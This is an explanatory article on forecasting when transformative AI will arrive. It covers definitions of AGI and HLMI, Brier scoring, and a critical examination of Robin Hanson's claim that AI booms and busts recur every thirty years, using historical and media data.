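# Predicting when transformative AI will arrive, and the claim that AI booms and busts recur every thirty years or so

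## What is being predicted, and how a prediction is scored

Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting means estimating when machines will reach a given level of ability and when this will affect the wider world. Since the 2010s, researchers, company heads, survey panels and forecasting websites have published dates for when machines will match people at most or all kinds of work, some of them only a few years away. Sceptics reply that people published such dates in every earlier boom and were wrong. The economist Robin Hanson, in *This Time Isn’t Different*, writes that these booms have come every few decades for centuries. Each time, he says, many people announced that machines would soon put everyone out of work, and each time machines kept displacing workers at the same slow and steady rate.

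A good part of this quarrel is between people who are dating different events.

### The events that people put dates on

Transformative AI is a term about consequences. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced it for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a great deal to judgment, he added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

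- It could do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as a surveillance or weapons technology might be.

A machine can therefore be transformative while lacking most human abilities, for instance by speeding up a few important sciences.

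The comparison with the industrial revolution is hard to apply. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that it is far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to cause a change on that scale. Readers also tend to underestimate how large a change the definition requires. Open Philanthropy later complained that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, and partly blamed loose talk of a "4th industrial revolution".

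High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is defined by what machines can do. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) told the AI researchers they surveyed that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Every task" includes plumbing and nursing as well as programming, and "more cheaply" excludes a robot that does the job at ten times the wage. Grace and colleagues adapted the term from an earlier survey that set a much lower bar, a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Both meanings are still in use. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, use the higher bar in their summary and the lower one in their list of definitions,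 so it is worth checking which definition an HLMI forecast uses.

Grace and colleagues asked some of their respondents a companion question about full automation of labor, defined as the point at which "machines could be built" to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Read literally, this cannot come later than HLMI, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks and HLMI already covers every task. Respondents nonetheless gave it far later dates, perhaps because they pictured jobs actually disappearing. Sarma and colleagues also read the question that way, writing that it requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the definition requires only that such machines could be built.

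Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the best-known of the terms and the worst defined. It generally means a machine that can do roughly what people can do across most mental work, but *Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds no agreed definition and notes that many definitions come from the companies that build the models. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare machines with a well-educated adult on ten cognitive abilities, each worth 10%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% in total, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score does not directly predict automation, so a machine could reach 100% before any office had changed how it works. Because the definitions differ so much, people disagree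 about whether AGI already exists. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has speculated that some commercial models already amount to a kind of AGI. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, rejected a commentator's claim that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition.

A milestone is much narrower, because it is a single specified machine achievement. Grace and colleagues asked when 32 of them would become feasible, including writing an essay for a high-school history class that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors, and folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee. Few AI forecasts concern anything more concrete, though some of the 32 are less clearly defined than others. One requires a machine to explain its moves in a computer game in a way that "feels concise and complete to a layman", and laymen can disagree about whether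 an explanation does.

Suppose an engineer who is optimistic about software and doubtful about robots answers all of these questions in late 2026 (the dates are invented). She gives 2030 for AGI in the sense of Hendrycks and colleagues, because she thinks memory is the main gap, and 2033 for the laundry. She gives 2040 for transformative AI, because she expects automated research to remake several industries well before robots work well. She gives 2060 for HLMI, because "every task" includes rewiring an old house for less than an electrician charges. For full automation of labor, she also says 2060 if the question is what machines could do, but 2100 if it is when the last human occupation will end, because she expects courts, churches and voters to want people in some jobs. Her answers span seventy years without contradicting each other. A newspaper could accurately report either that she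 expects AGI within four years or that she expects some human occupations to last until 2100.

Sarma and colleagues explain such gaps by distinguishing when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when everyday products use it and when it measurably affects the economy or security. AI researchers mostly forecast when the capability will exist, while economists mostly forecast when the economy will change, so "AGI by 2030" and "no major labor impact until 2045" can both be right. In American manufacturing, productivity gains lagged the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades, although software spreads faster than wiring. AI has already shown a small gap of this kind. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic job tasks, soon after its release, while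 the economic effects of AI remained muted.

Better definitions would not end the argument, because people can agree on an event and still disagree about when, or whether, it will happen. Cotra proposes that we stop asking whether AGI has arrived and watch for a more clear-cut milestone, an AI population that could survive and grow indefinitely without any humans. She thinks this is plausible within five to ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she discussed it with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who believes it might never happen.

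### Four things that can rise and fall

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for AI, and interest in it, fall sharply after a boom. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* describes past winters in these terms: disappointment cut interest and funding, and both recovered once the field made more progress. Sarma and colleagues, however, describe a winter as a time when research advances decrease. A collapse in funding and a drop in discoveries are different events, and an argument about cycles needs to keep at least four quantities apart:

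- public attention, such as news coverage and public worry;
- money, such as investment and research grants;
- research activity, such as the number of people who enter the field and the papers they publish;
- what the machines can do.

Attention, money and research activity can all fall because they depend on what people do, and people can stop. In a "winter", machine ability would level off rather than fall, because working programs remain after investors leave. The four are connected, since money buys researchers and computers. A long enough funding shortage would slow the machines' improvement, though not necessarily at once or in proportion.

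Hanson wrote a parable about this around 1986, when he was a disillusioned young AI researcher. A king hears of gold in the western hills and pays for a grand programme of theorists and bulldozers, which digs where digging is convenient. A few old-fashioned prospectors pan in remote streams and find some gold. After many years of little success, the king cuts off all funding. A postscript adds that there was gold in the hills, and still is.

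Hanson also gives a reason why machine ability could grow quickly while employment changes little. Suppose that every job has a threshold, the level of machine ability at which a machine displaces the worker, and that these thresholds are spread fairly evenly across many orders of magnitude. Steady exponential progress then removes jobs at a slow and steady rate. To use invented numbers, if the thresholds cover 20 powers of ten and machines improve tenfold every five years, machines take one-twentieth of all jobs every five years, or 1% a year for a century. This result depends on the even spread. If half of all office jobs had thresholds within two neighbouring powers of ten, machines would take those jobs in a single decade, and the slow displacement of earlier decades would have given no warning.

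Three claims therefore need separate evidence: that interest in AI will fall, that progress will stall, and that full automation of human work is far off. A crash in AI shares would be good evidence that interest is falling. It would not settle whether progress will stall, and it would provide almost no evidence about whether full automation is twenty or two hundred years away.

### What makes a forecast scorable

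Scoring a forecast requires a date, a probability and rules set in advance that a referee can use to decide whether the event happened. The rules are called resolution criteria, and the referee's decision is called the resolution.

Good criteria take work. An early wording of Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a question on a public forecasting site, counted as AGI a single unified system that could do four things:

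- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell machine from human in conversation, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of commonsense reading;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
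- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

Either a direct demonstration or a confident and credible statement by the developers would settle the question. If people disputed the result, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing would vote. The resolution date would be the day somebody first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if the vote came later.

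Rules like these make a question decidable by narrowing it, so a machine could pass all four tests without replacing any accountants. Sarma and colleagues suspect that this narrowing makes the dates on forecasting platforms earlier than those in surveys with broader definitions. Karnofsky's essay uses a looser definition. In 2016 he estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. That gives a deadline and a minimum probability, but anyone judging the forecast in 2036 would have to apply a definition that he himself calls "far from precise".

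"AI is overhyped" contains no event, date or probability. It compares expectations with reality without specifying whose expectations or which part of reality. "A bust is coming" names an event of sorts, but it has no date, so no year can refute it. Someone could repeat it every January, be wrong for ten years, and still claim to have been right when share prices fell in the eleventh. "AGI is coming soon" has the same problem. A date isn't enough without a probability, because the "plausibly" attached to Cotra's five to ten years could mean 15% or 60%. An invented example of a forecast that could be scored is a 40% chance that the combined capital spending of four named companies will be at least 30% lower in 2028 than in 2026, according to their annual reports, which would all be out by the spring of 2029.

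### The Brier score

The usual way of scoring such forecasts comes from meteorology. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to say anything other than what they believed. In its common modern form, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all the forecasts:

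B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to event i, xᵢ is its outcome and n is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. Brier's original formula also adds the error on the opposite outcome, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones.

Suppose Ann and Bob forecast whether a machine will win a certain mathematics contest by the end of the year. Ann gives it an 80% chance and Bob gives it 20%. If the machine wins, Ann scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and Bob scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If it doesn't, their scores are swapped.

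| Probability given | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

As the row for 50% shows, a forecaster who publishes only a median date earns 0.25 whatever happens. "My median for AGI is 2035", for example, means a 50% chance of AGI by 2035. A scorer therefore needs other points on the forecaster's probability curve. Grace and colleagues collected them by asking some respondents for the years by which an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and others for its chance of happening within 10, 25 and 50 years.

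A forecaster gets the best expected score by announcing the probability she believes. If she believes 30% and announces q, she should expect a score of 0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q², which equals 0.21 + (q − 0.3)². This is lowest, and so best, when q is 0.3. If she announces 0% to sound hard-headed, her expected score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30.

A score also needs a baseline for comparison. In Brier's worked example, a forecaster gave ten probabilities of rain, and it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, while a forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another and said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Weather records supply this baseline, but transformative AI has no such records, and much of the dispute about earlier booms is over the reference class, the set of past cases that should be used instead.

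A single outcome usually reveals little about whether a forecast was reasonable. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a probability slightly below 30% that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028, up from around 15% before. If we round the new figure to 30% and the event happens, the new forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49 and the old one 0.72, where lower is better, and the outcome favours the new forecast by two to one. If the event does not happen, the outcome favours the old forecast by only 85 to 70. Neither result would show that 30% was a mistake, because events that deserve a 30% probability happen about three times in ten. A single outcome can be much stronger evidence against an extreme forecast. If someone gave 1% to an event that then happened, the outcome favours a 30% forecast over theirs by thirty to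 one.

Many forecasts are needed to check whether events that someone gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Brier sorted 85 rain forecasts by the probability stated and found that when the forecaster had said 80% or more, it rained only half the time. AI forecasters rarely have 85 resolved questions, and the outcomes tend to be correlated. If ten independent events each have a 30% chance, the chance that none of them happens is under 3%, but for ten correlated AI milestones it is higher. Correlation also makes successes harder to interpret. A single advance in language models can produce an essay, a translation and a working program in the same year, so a forecaster who predicted all three may have been right only about that advance.

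## The historical argument for a thirty-year cycle

Hanson's reference class is a list of earlier bursts of excitement and worry about machines. The list begins well before computers existed, and the bursts differ a good deal in what people expected, how much they spent and what they got.

### Automation worries before AI and alongside it

The earliest burst Hanson mentions came in the 1820s, when many people feared that the machines of the industrial revolution would take every job. He puts another in the 1910s but gives no details.

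There is more evidence for the 1930s. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, 2022) describes how the Great Depression made economists worry. John Maynard Keynes wrote an essay on the future of technology and unemployment. In a 1938 book, Alvin Hansen (not Hanson) feared that growth was over because population growth and technological innovation had both run out. This is nearly the opposite of the fear Hanson's argument needs, which is that machines will take everybody's job. The 1930s also had no boom for investors to abandon. Hanson points to heavy investment in technology before the crash of 1929, but that investment came in the 1920s and had ended before the worry began.

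Americans worried about automation again in the mid-twentieth century. The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* describes it as a hot topic among journalists, social scientists and policymakers. Hanson (2015), in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, notes that top academics were among those giving warnings in the 1960s, and that they attracted a lot of press. They had only early computers to judge from. ENIAC, the first computer, weighed 30 tons and at first could store only twenty ten-digit numbers, according to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020). The debate ended suddenly in the mid-1960s.

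### The first AI boom and how it ended

AI took its name from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, and its early results were striking. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) recounts that the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, John Shaw and Herbert Simon, soon proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to sort visual patterns, and his project was supposed to lead eventually to machines that could form concepts, translate languages and collate military intelligence. *The Prospect of an AI Winter* quotes a 1958 *New York Times* report that went further, calling the perceptron the embryo of a computer that would walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious.

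Luke Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early predictions to their original sources for Open Philanthropy and places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion in science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

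Some of the best-known promises look weaker in context. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article made at least one basic error, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected adult human-level machines within twenty years, and 42% thought they would take more than fifty.

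Funding fell in stages and for several reasons. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none would soon, and the US government cancelled all its funding for machine translation. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest perceptrons cannot compute certain elementary functions, such as "exclusive or" (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). Funding for neural networks then dwindled to almost nothing. The British government ended support for the field at all but two universities on the basis of James Lighthill's critical review, published in 1973. DARPA, the US military's research agency, cut its funding at about the same time, but a new law was also pushing it away from all basic research.

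A real technical failure led to the cuts. The historian Daniel Crevier, whom Muehlhauser quotes, writes that the methods of the 1960s worked only on carefully simplified problems. Aggarwal also points to the price of computing in *The Current Hype Cycle in Artificial Intelligence*, writing that in 1974 an artificial neural network the size of a human brain would have cost the entire American GDP.

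Historians disagree about whether the field as a whole had a winter from 1974 to 1980, the traditional dates. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of applications sustained overall funding. A student who arrived at MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 also remembered it as growing explosively.

### Expert systems, then deep learning

The boom of the 1980s centered on expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow job. One of them, R1, configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. DuPont had 100 such systems in use and 500 in development. In 1981, Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States responded with a research consortium.

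This boom delivered real savings, and its experts mostly promised more of them. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few of them discussed anything like HLMI as a medium-term prospect. Newspapers were less careful. Hanson remembers reading in 1982 or 1983 that AI was about to transform the economy, and he left graduate school for Silicon Valley in 1984 because he roughly believed it.

The second AI winter is usually dated from 1987 to 1993. *The Prospect of an AI Winter* reports that expert systems proved brittle and failed to scale, and that the neural networks of the time learned slowly and handled unfamiliar cases badly. It estimates that chips of the early 2020s gave a million to ten million times more computing per dollar than the specialised computers sold for AI work during that winter.

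Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, started the boom of the 2010s. The basic idea was old, but faster computers and more data had made it practical. As programs began to match people at games, image classification and other narrow tasks, forecasts became more ambitious. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". Hanson objected that the figure came mainly from their own labelling of 70 jobs as automatable or not, with almost no explanation of how they chose. IBM's Watson beat people at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but later fell far short of expectations in cancer hospitals.

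In this last case, funders have not yet withdrawn their money. Hanson, in *This AI Boom Will Also Bust* (2016), expected a bust soon. He thought the boom was past its peak in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, dated 24 November 2022, six days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The different versions of the cycle

Hanson has given different dates for the bursts. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he listed the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, the 1990s and the boom then under way. Three years later, in the Future of Life Institute interview, he added the 1910s and the 1820s, and he placed the third of his earlier bursts somewhere in the 1980s and 90s. He was speaking off the cuff both times, and his most exact figure for the interval is "roughly every 30 years".

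Chauvet instead examines critics' arguments against AI and sees them peaking around 1958, 1988 and 2018. In the first round, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people do not think in discrete steps as a computer does. He also described the field's recurrent pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". In the second, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart criticised both rule-based programs and the revived neural networks, while Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain how thoughts combine. In the third, Gary Marcus listed ten limits of deep learning, including its need for large amounts of data and its inability to distinguish causation from correlation.

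Chauvet concludes that an AI winter generally follows such exchanges. During the winter a few researchers make quiet theoretical advances, which combine with steadily improving computers to produce the next round of successes. In this version, machine ability keeps rising while the same argument about it recurs. Chauvet relies on a reading of well-known texts, without quantitative analysis, and the dates are less exact than they look. Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the main text of the "1958" critique, came out in 1965, so the gaps between the main critiques are 23 and 30 years.

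Aggarwal counts only two hype cycles. The first boomed from 1956 to 1973, and the present one strongly reminded him of it. He leaves out expert systems, so his two cycles are more than forty-five years apart. He also predicted that the boldest expectations of the 2010s would not come true within fifteen years, because nobody yet knew how to give a machine common sense.

| Version | Bursts or peaks | Gaps in years |
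|---|---|---|
| Hanson in 2019 | 1930s, 1960s–70s, 1990s, 2010s | 30–40, 20–30, 20 |
| Hanson in 2022 | 1910s, 1930s, 1960s, 1980s–90s, 2010s | 20, 30, 20–30, 20–30 |
| Chauvet | 1958, 1988, 2018 | 30, 30 |
| Aggarwal | 1956–73, 2010s | over 45 |

### The argument, premise by premise

Put together from Hanson's various statements, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Bursts of interest in automation, and worry about it, recur about every thirty years.
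2. In each burst, many people forecast that machines would soon take most or all jobs.
3. Those forecasts failed, and machines went on displacing workers slowly.
4. The present burst does not differ from the earlier ones in any way that matters.
5. So the present forecasts will probably fail too.

The conclusion does not depend on the thirty-year interval, since it would follow just as well if premise 1 were only that bursts have happened several times. The interval does matter for a separate forecast of when interest will next fall and rise.

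Premise 1 is weak as a claim about timing. Labels like "the 1930s" are coarse, so bursts dated two decades apart could be anywhere from 11 to 29 years apart. Any five bursts running from the 1910s to the 2010s average about 25 years apart, wherever the middle three fall, so that average isn't evidence of a regular cycle. A thirty-year cycle should also have produced two bursts in the 90 years between the 1820s and the 1910s, but Hanson mentions none. If his third modern burst belongs to the 1990s, as he said in 2019, it overlaps with the second AI winter. The surge that followed ChatGPT also fits a thirty-year cycle poorly. If it continues the boom of the 2010s, that boom will peak at least forty years after expert systems did in the mid-1980s. If it is a new burst, it came within about ten years of the last one.

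Premise 2 is well supported for the 1960s but doubtful for the bursts before and after. In the earlier burst, Hansen feared stagnation. In the 1980s the experts were mostly selling narrow programs, and The Wilson Quarterly reports that Americans mostly blamed the economic troubles of the 1970s and 80s on Japanese imports. Hanson did encounter excited predictions at the time, so the burst was real, but it is a poor example of a field staking its reputation on full automation and being wrong. That leaves the boom of 1956 to 1973 as the one clear case in which leading AI researchers wrongly forecast human-level machines within a few decades.

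Premise 3 holds for the boldest forecasts. Machines did not take all the jobs in 1840 or 1980, and Hanson's own study of about 900 kinds of American jobs found no acceleration in automation between 1999 and 2019. But some narrower forecasts came true, though they took several times longer than predicted. IBM's computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Adequate machine translation arrived in the mid-2010s, half a century after the US government gave up on it.

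Hanson defends premise 4 in *This Time Isn't Different* by answering the columnist David Brooks. Brooks, following the writer Kevin Kelly, had argued that this time is different because hardware is cheaper, algorithms are better and data is more plentiful. Hanson makes the good point that these things were also true in most of the previous booms. He gives the same reply to people who point to astonishing demonstrations, since such demonstrations were the main evidence in every previous boom.

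That refutes any case that rests entirely on a trend or a demo. It does not show that the present resembles the past, because a steady trend can take a quantity to a level it has never reached. Aggarwal estimates that computing is now about 1.1 million times better, in cost and speed, than it was in the 1970s. He concludes that this has largely removed one of the two obstacles that ended the first boom, limited computing power, and that the other, the lack of common sense, remains. Hanson's step from an unchanged trend to unchanged results depends on job thresholds being evenly spread. He infers that spread from the steady displacement of jobs in the past, which covers only the thresholds that machines have already crossed.

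### "No more than one in five"

Hanson argues for judging a forecast by how similar forecasts turned out, rather than by the reasons people give for it. A small group of passionate advocates knows every detail, while the many sceptics have other things to do, so the advocates will sound better informed whether or not they are right. An outsider can't settle the matter by listening, but if similar advocates have appeared several times, the outsider can check how they did. If this has happened five times, Hanson says, the chance this time is "maybe no more than one in five".

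The classic way to make such an estimate exact is Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose that each burst has the same unknown chance p of being the one whose forecasts come true, and that before looking at any history we treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n bursts that all failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is

∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Five failures therefore give one in seven, or 14%, a little below Hanson's ceiling. The answer moves with the list of cases.

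| Earlier bursts counted as failures | n | Chance for the present one |
|---|---|---|
| The AI boom of 1956–73 only | 1 | 33% |
| That boom and expert systems | 2 | 25% |
| 1930s, 1960s–70s, 1990s | 3 | 20% |
| 1910s, 1930s, 1960s, 1980s | 4 | 17% |
| The same four and the 1820s | 5 | 14% |

The estimates near the top of this table suit readers who accept the doubts about premise 2. Even the bottom row's 14% chance that machines will soon take most jobs would be among the most important facts about the coming decades, and Hanson grants that a one-in-five chance could be worth attention.

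Much of the result comes from the starting assumption. With no history at all, the rule gives a prediction of imminent full automation a 1/2 chance of being right. Someone who started at 10% (with a prior distribution proportional to (1 − p)⁸) would arrive at 1/(n + 10) after n failures, which is 9% after one failure and 7% after five. The dispute about which bursts to count would hardly change that person's estimate.

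The estimate also depends on whether we count bursts or years. About 70 years have passed since 1956 without human-level machines. If we treat each year as a trial, the chance of success within the next m years after n years of failure is m/(n + m + 1). For the next thirty years, that is 30/101, or about 30%. Counting from 1820 instead lowers it to 13%. Hanson objects to assuming a constant yearly chance. That assumption makes sense if human-level AI could arrive all at once at any moment, but he thinks progress comes mostly in small pieces. If it does, and we are still far away, the chance for the next few years is well below the long-run average.

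His confidence comes mainly from that "if". In the same interview, he would say only that the fast view's chance of being right was above one in a thousand, and that he wasn't sure how much above. Five bursts are too few to yield a figure like that. His expectation of centuries rests on a separate calculation. He informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in twenty years, and a typical answer was 5 to 10% of the way to human level. At that pace, reaching human level would take two to four centuries in total. This estimate depends on the pace, not on whether booms recur.

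### Why booms might recur

A good explanation of past booms would help us judge whether to expect the next one to end like the last. The most familiar explanation is that researchers overpromise to funders, who leave when the results fall short. This fits the translation projects, the Lighthill report and expert systems. *The Prospect of an AI Winter* treats it as the main cause, arguing that investors would have kept funding AI through an economic downturn if it had shown good results. But if overpromising causes the busts, booms have no fixed length, and a boom that delivers enough need not end in a bust.

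Forgetting is another possible explanation for the cycle. Thirty years is roughly the length of a career, so perhaps a new boom has to wait until the people who remember the last failure have retired. Muehlhauser's reading goes against this, because the failure of the early hype was widely known and remembered in the field, and some older researchers warned their younger colleagues against overclaiming when money returned in the early 1980s. Outsiders may forget faster. Hanson, who describes himself in those years as young, naive and impressionable, believed the newspapers only about ten years after the Lighthill report. So forgetting may help to explain how a boom recruits people, but it doesn't explain a thirty-year gap.

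The third explanation, which Hanson himself offers, is hardware. Many programming methods are useless until computers are cheap enough to run them, so falling prices keep making new methods practical. Aggarwal and Chauvet give a similar account of neural networks, which researchers understood in outline decades before they could train large ones. This is the most hopeful explanation, because it means that each boom starts from a real advance. But it doesn't explain a thirty-year period either. If the computing a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows about 33,000-fold in thirty years, and there is no obvious reason why important new methods should become practical each time it grows by that much.

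Mokyr suggests a simpler explanation for fears about jobs, as opposed to excitement about AI. Such fears have often appeared when economic growth was flagging. This fits the 1930s well. It might also explain why the American automation debate ended abruptly in the mid-1960s, when unemployment was low and computers were still improving. If Mokyr is right, the next burst of worry should follow the next economic downturn, and we will learn little about the machines from its timing.

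### Objections to the reference class

An obvious objection is that the cases are very few and people chose them in hindsight. Nobody in 1930 defined a "burst of concern about automation" and then counted the ones that followed. Someone looking back can include or omit the 1820s, and can date a burst to the 1980s or the 1990s. Hanson can answer that Laplace's rule already allows for the small number of cases, and that failure is more likely than success in every row of the table. This is a fair defence of the conclusion that the boldest forecasts are more likely to fail than come true, but it doesn't support the thirty-year period, which depends on the dates being right.

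*Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* concedes that deep learning researchers have proved sceptics wrong before, and answers that "the past doesn't predict the future". This reply is aimed at enthusiasts, but it applies equally to Hanson's argument, since past failed forecasts would then be no guide to the next one either. Both records probably count for something. They are compatible, because the sceptics were mostly wrong about particular abilities and the enthusiasts were mostly wrong about dates.

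One could also compare the present with other investment booms. EconoFact points to railways and the internet. In both cases, expectations crashed and productivity gains were limited for years, but the long-run returns were sizeable. These examples support a forecast that investors will lose money, but not one that the technology will stall, since people kept building railways after the panic of 1873.

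The most serious difficulty is that some events happen only once. If machines ever become able to take over all human work, the record just before that happens will consist entirely of failed forecasts that it was about to happen, as it would if the event were still three hundred years away. The record shows only that the event hasn't happened yet. Chess and translation followed the same pattern. By 1990, forecasts of a computer chess champion had been failing for more than thirty years, and a computer beat the human champion in 1997. Hanson accepts the general point, since he expects robots to take nearly all jobs eventually and compares them with floods and wars, which also happen eventually.

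He can still say that excitement has been a bad signal. If bursts of forecasts come along whether or not the event is near, then another burst should barely change what we would have believed in a quiet year. This seems right, and it removes one bad reason for expecting full automation soon. But to decide what we should believe in a quiet year, we still have to look at what the machines can do and how fast they are improving.

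## Do measured series show a cycle?

The dates in the historical argument come mostly from memory and from well-known texts. We can check them against counts of articles, papers, conference attendees and dollars, but only if a series is long enough and measures the same thing throughout.

### Thirty years of one newspaper

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) measured attention to AI in the *New York Times*. Fast and Horvitz collected every article from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than three million, and searched for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each of the roughly 8,000 matching paragraphs, rated how closely it concerned AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future, and ticked any specific hopes or fears it expressed. Fast and Horvitz then dropped the irrelevant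 paragraphs and, for each year, divided the number of articles that remained by the total number the newspaper published.

Coverage fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. The fall fits the usual date for the start of the second AI winter, though the low came two years after that winter is supposed to have ended. Coverage was still climbing when the data stopped, so the second high came at least 29 years after the first. That is compatible with a thirty-year cycle, a forty-year cycle or no cycle at all.

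Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the period. So during the winter the newspaper mostly wrote less about AI rather than turning against it. Complaints that AI was progressing too slowly were most common in 1988. They became more common again shortly before 2016, but many of the later articles were about the earlier disappointment.

The series gives some support to Hanson's claim that worry accompanies excitement. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI more than tripled from its 1980s level, and fear for jobs rose sharply in the last years of the series. But these finer results rest on limited data. The workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, and Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if just one of the three workers had ticked it. Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on military uses of AI and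 found that about 81% of the labels were right.

The newspaper data for 1956 to 1986 consist only of short abstracts. Just 40 of these mention AI, the first in 1977. A search for "AI" therefore misses the boom of 1956–73, which the newspaper covered under other names, as in its excited 1958 report on the perceptron.

### When the word goes out of fashion

Counts of the term "AI" are especially unreliable during a bust, because some of the fall comes from people renaming their work. The AI researcher Ted Senator writes in *Implications for AI Research* (2026), which compares the expert systems boom with the present one, that applicants for funding avoid the term during a bust and offer "machine intelligence" or "decision support" instead. In the Computer History Museum's *Is Today's AI Boom Different?* (2025), the curator Marc Weber recalls that past busts made the term toxic while companies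 went on using the technology. The founders of Siri, the voice assistant that Apple bought, pitched it as a "do engine".

The longest series of word frequencies comes from *A History of AI*, which uses Google's Ngram Viewer to chart how often "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems" appeared in books between 1950 and 2022. The chart spans both AI winters, but "expert systems" names one technology, which was partly absorbed into other software. Senator notes that rule-based processing became a feature of ordinary databases. The phrase could therefore fall out of use while companies kept running the rules.

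Senator also counted titles at a conference for AI applications already in use, which began in 1989. The word "expert" appeared in 6 of 30 titles that year, 8 of 21 in 1991, 1 of 19 in 1992, and 5 of 16 in both 1993 and 1994. The highest share, 38% in 1991, came in the middle of the second winter. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people were still using expert systems after the excitement had gone. By contrast, his count of titles on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, rose every year at the main conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, from one in 2022 to two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025.

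### Conferences and papers

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019), part of a yearly data collection that began at Stanford University in 2017, charts attendance at large conferences as far back as 1984, but it defines "large" as more than 3,000 people in 2019. That definition would leave out a conference that was huge in 1986 but had shrunk below 3,000 by 2019, so the selection favours growth. IJCAI, one of the older conferences, met only every other year until 2014, and the report fills each gap with the average of the meetings on either side, which would hide a one-year peak.

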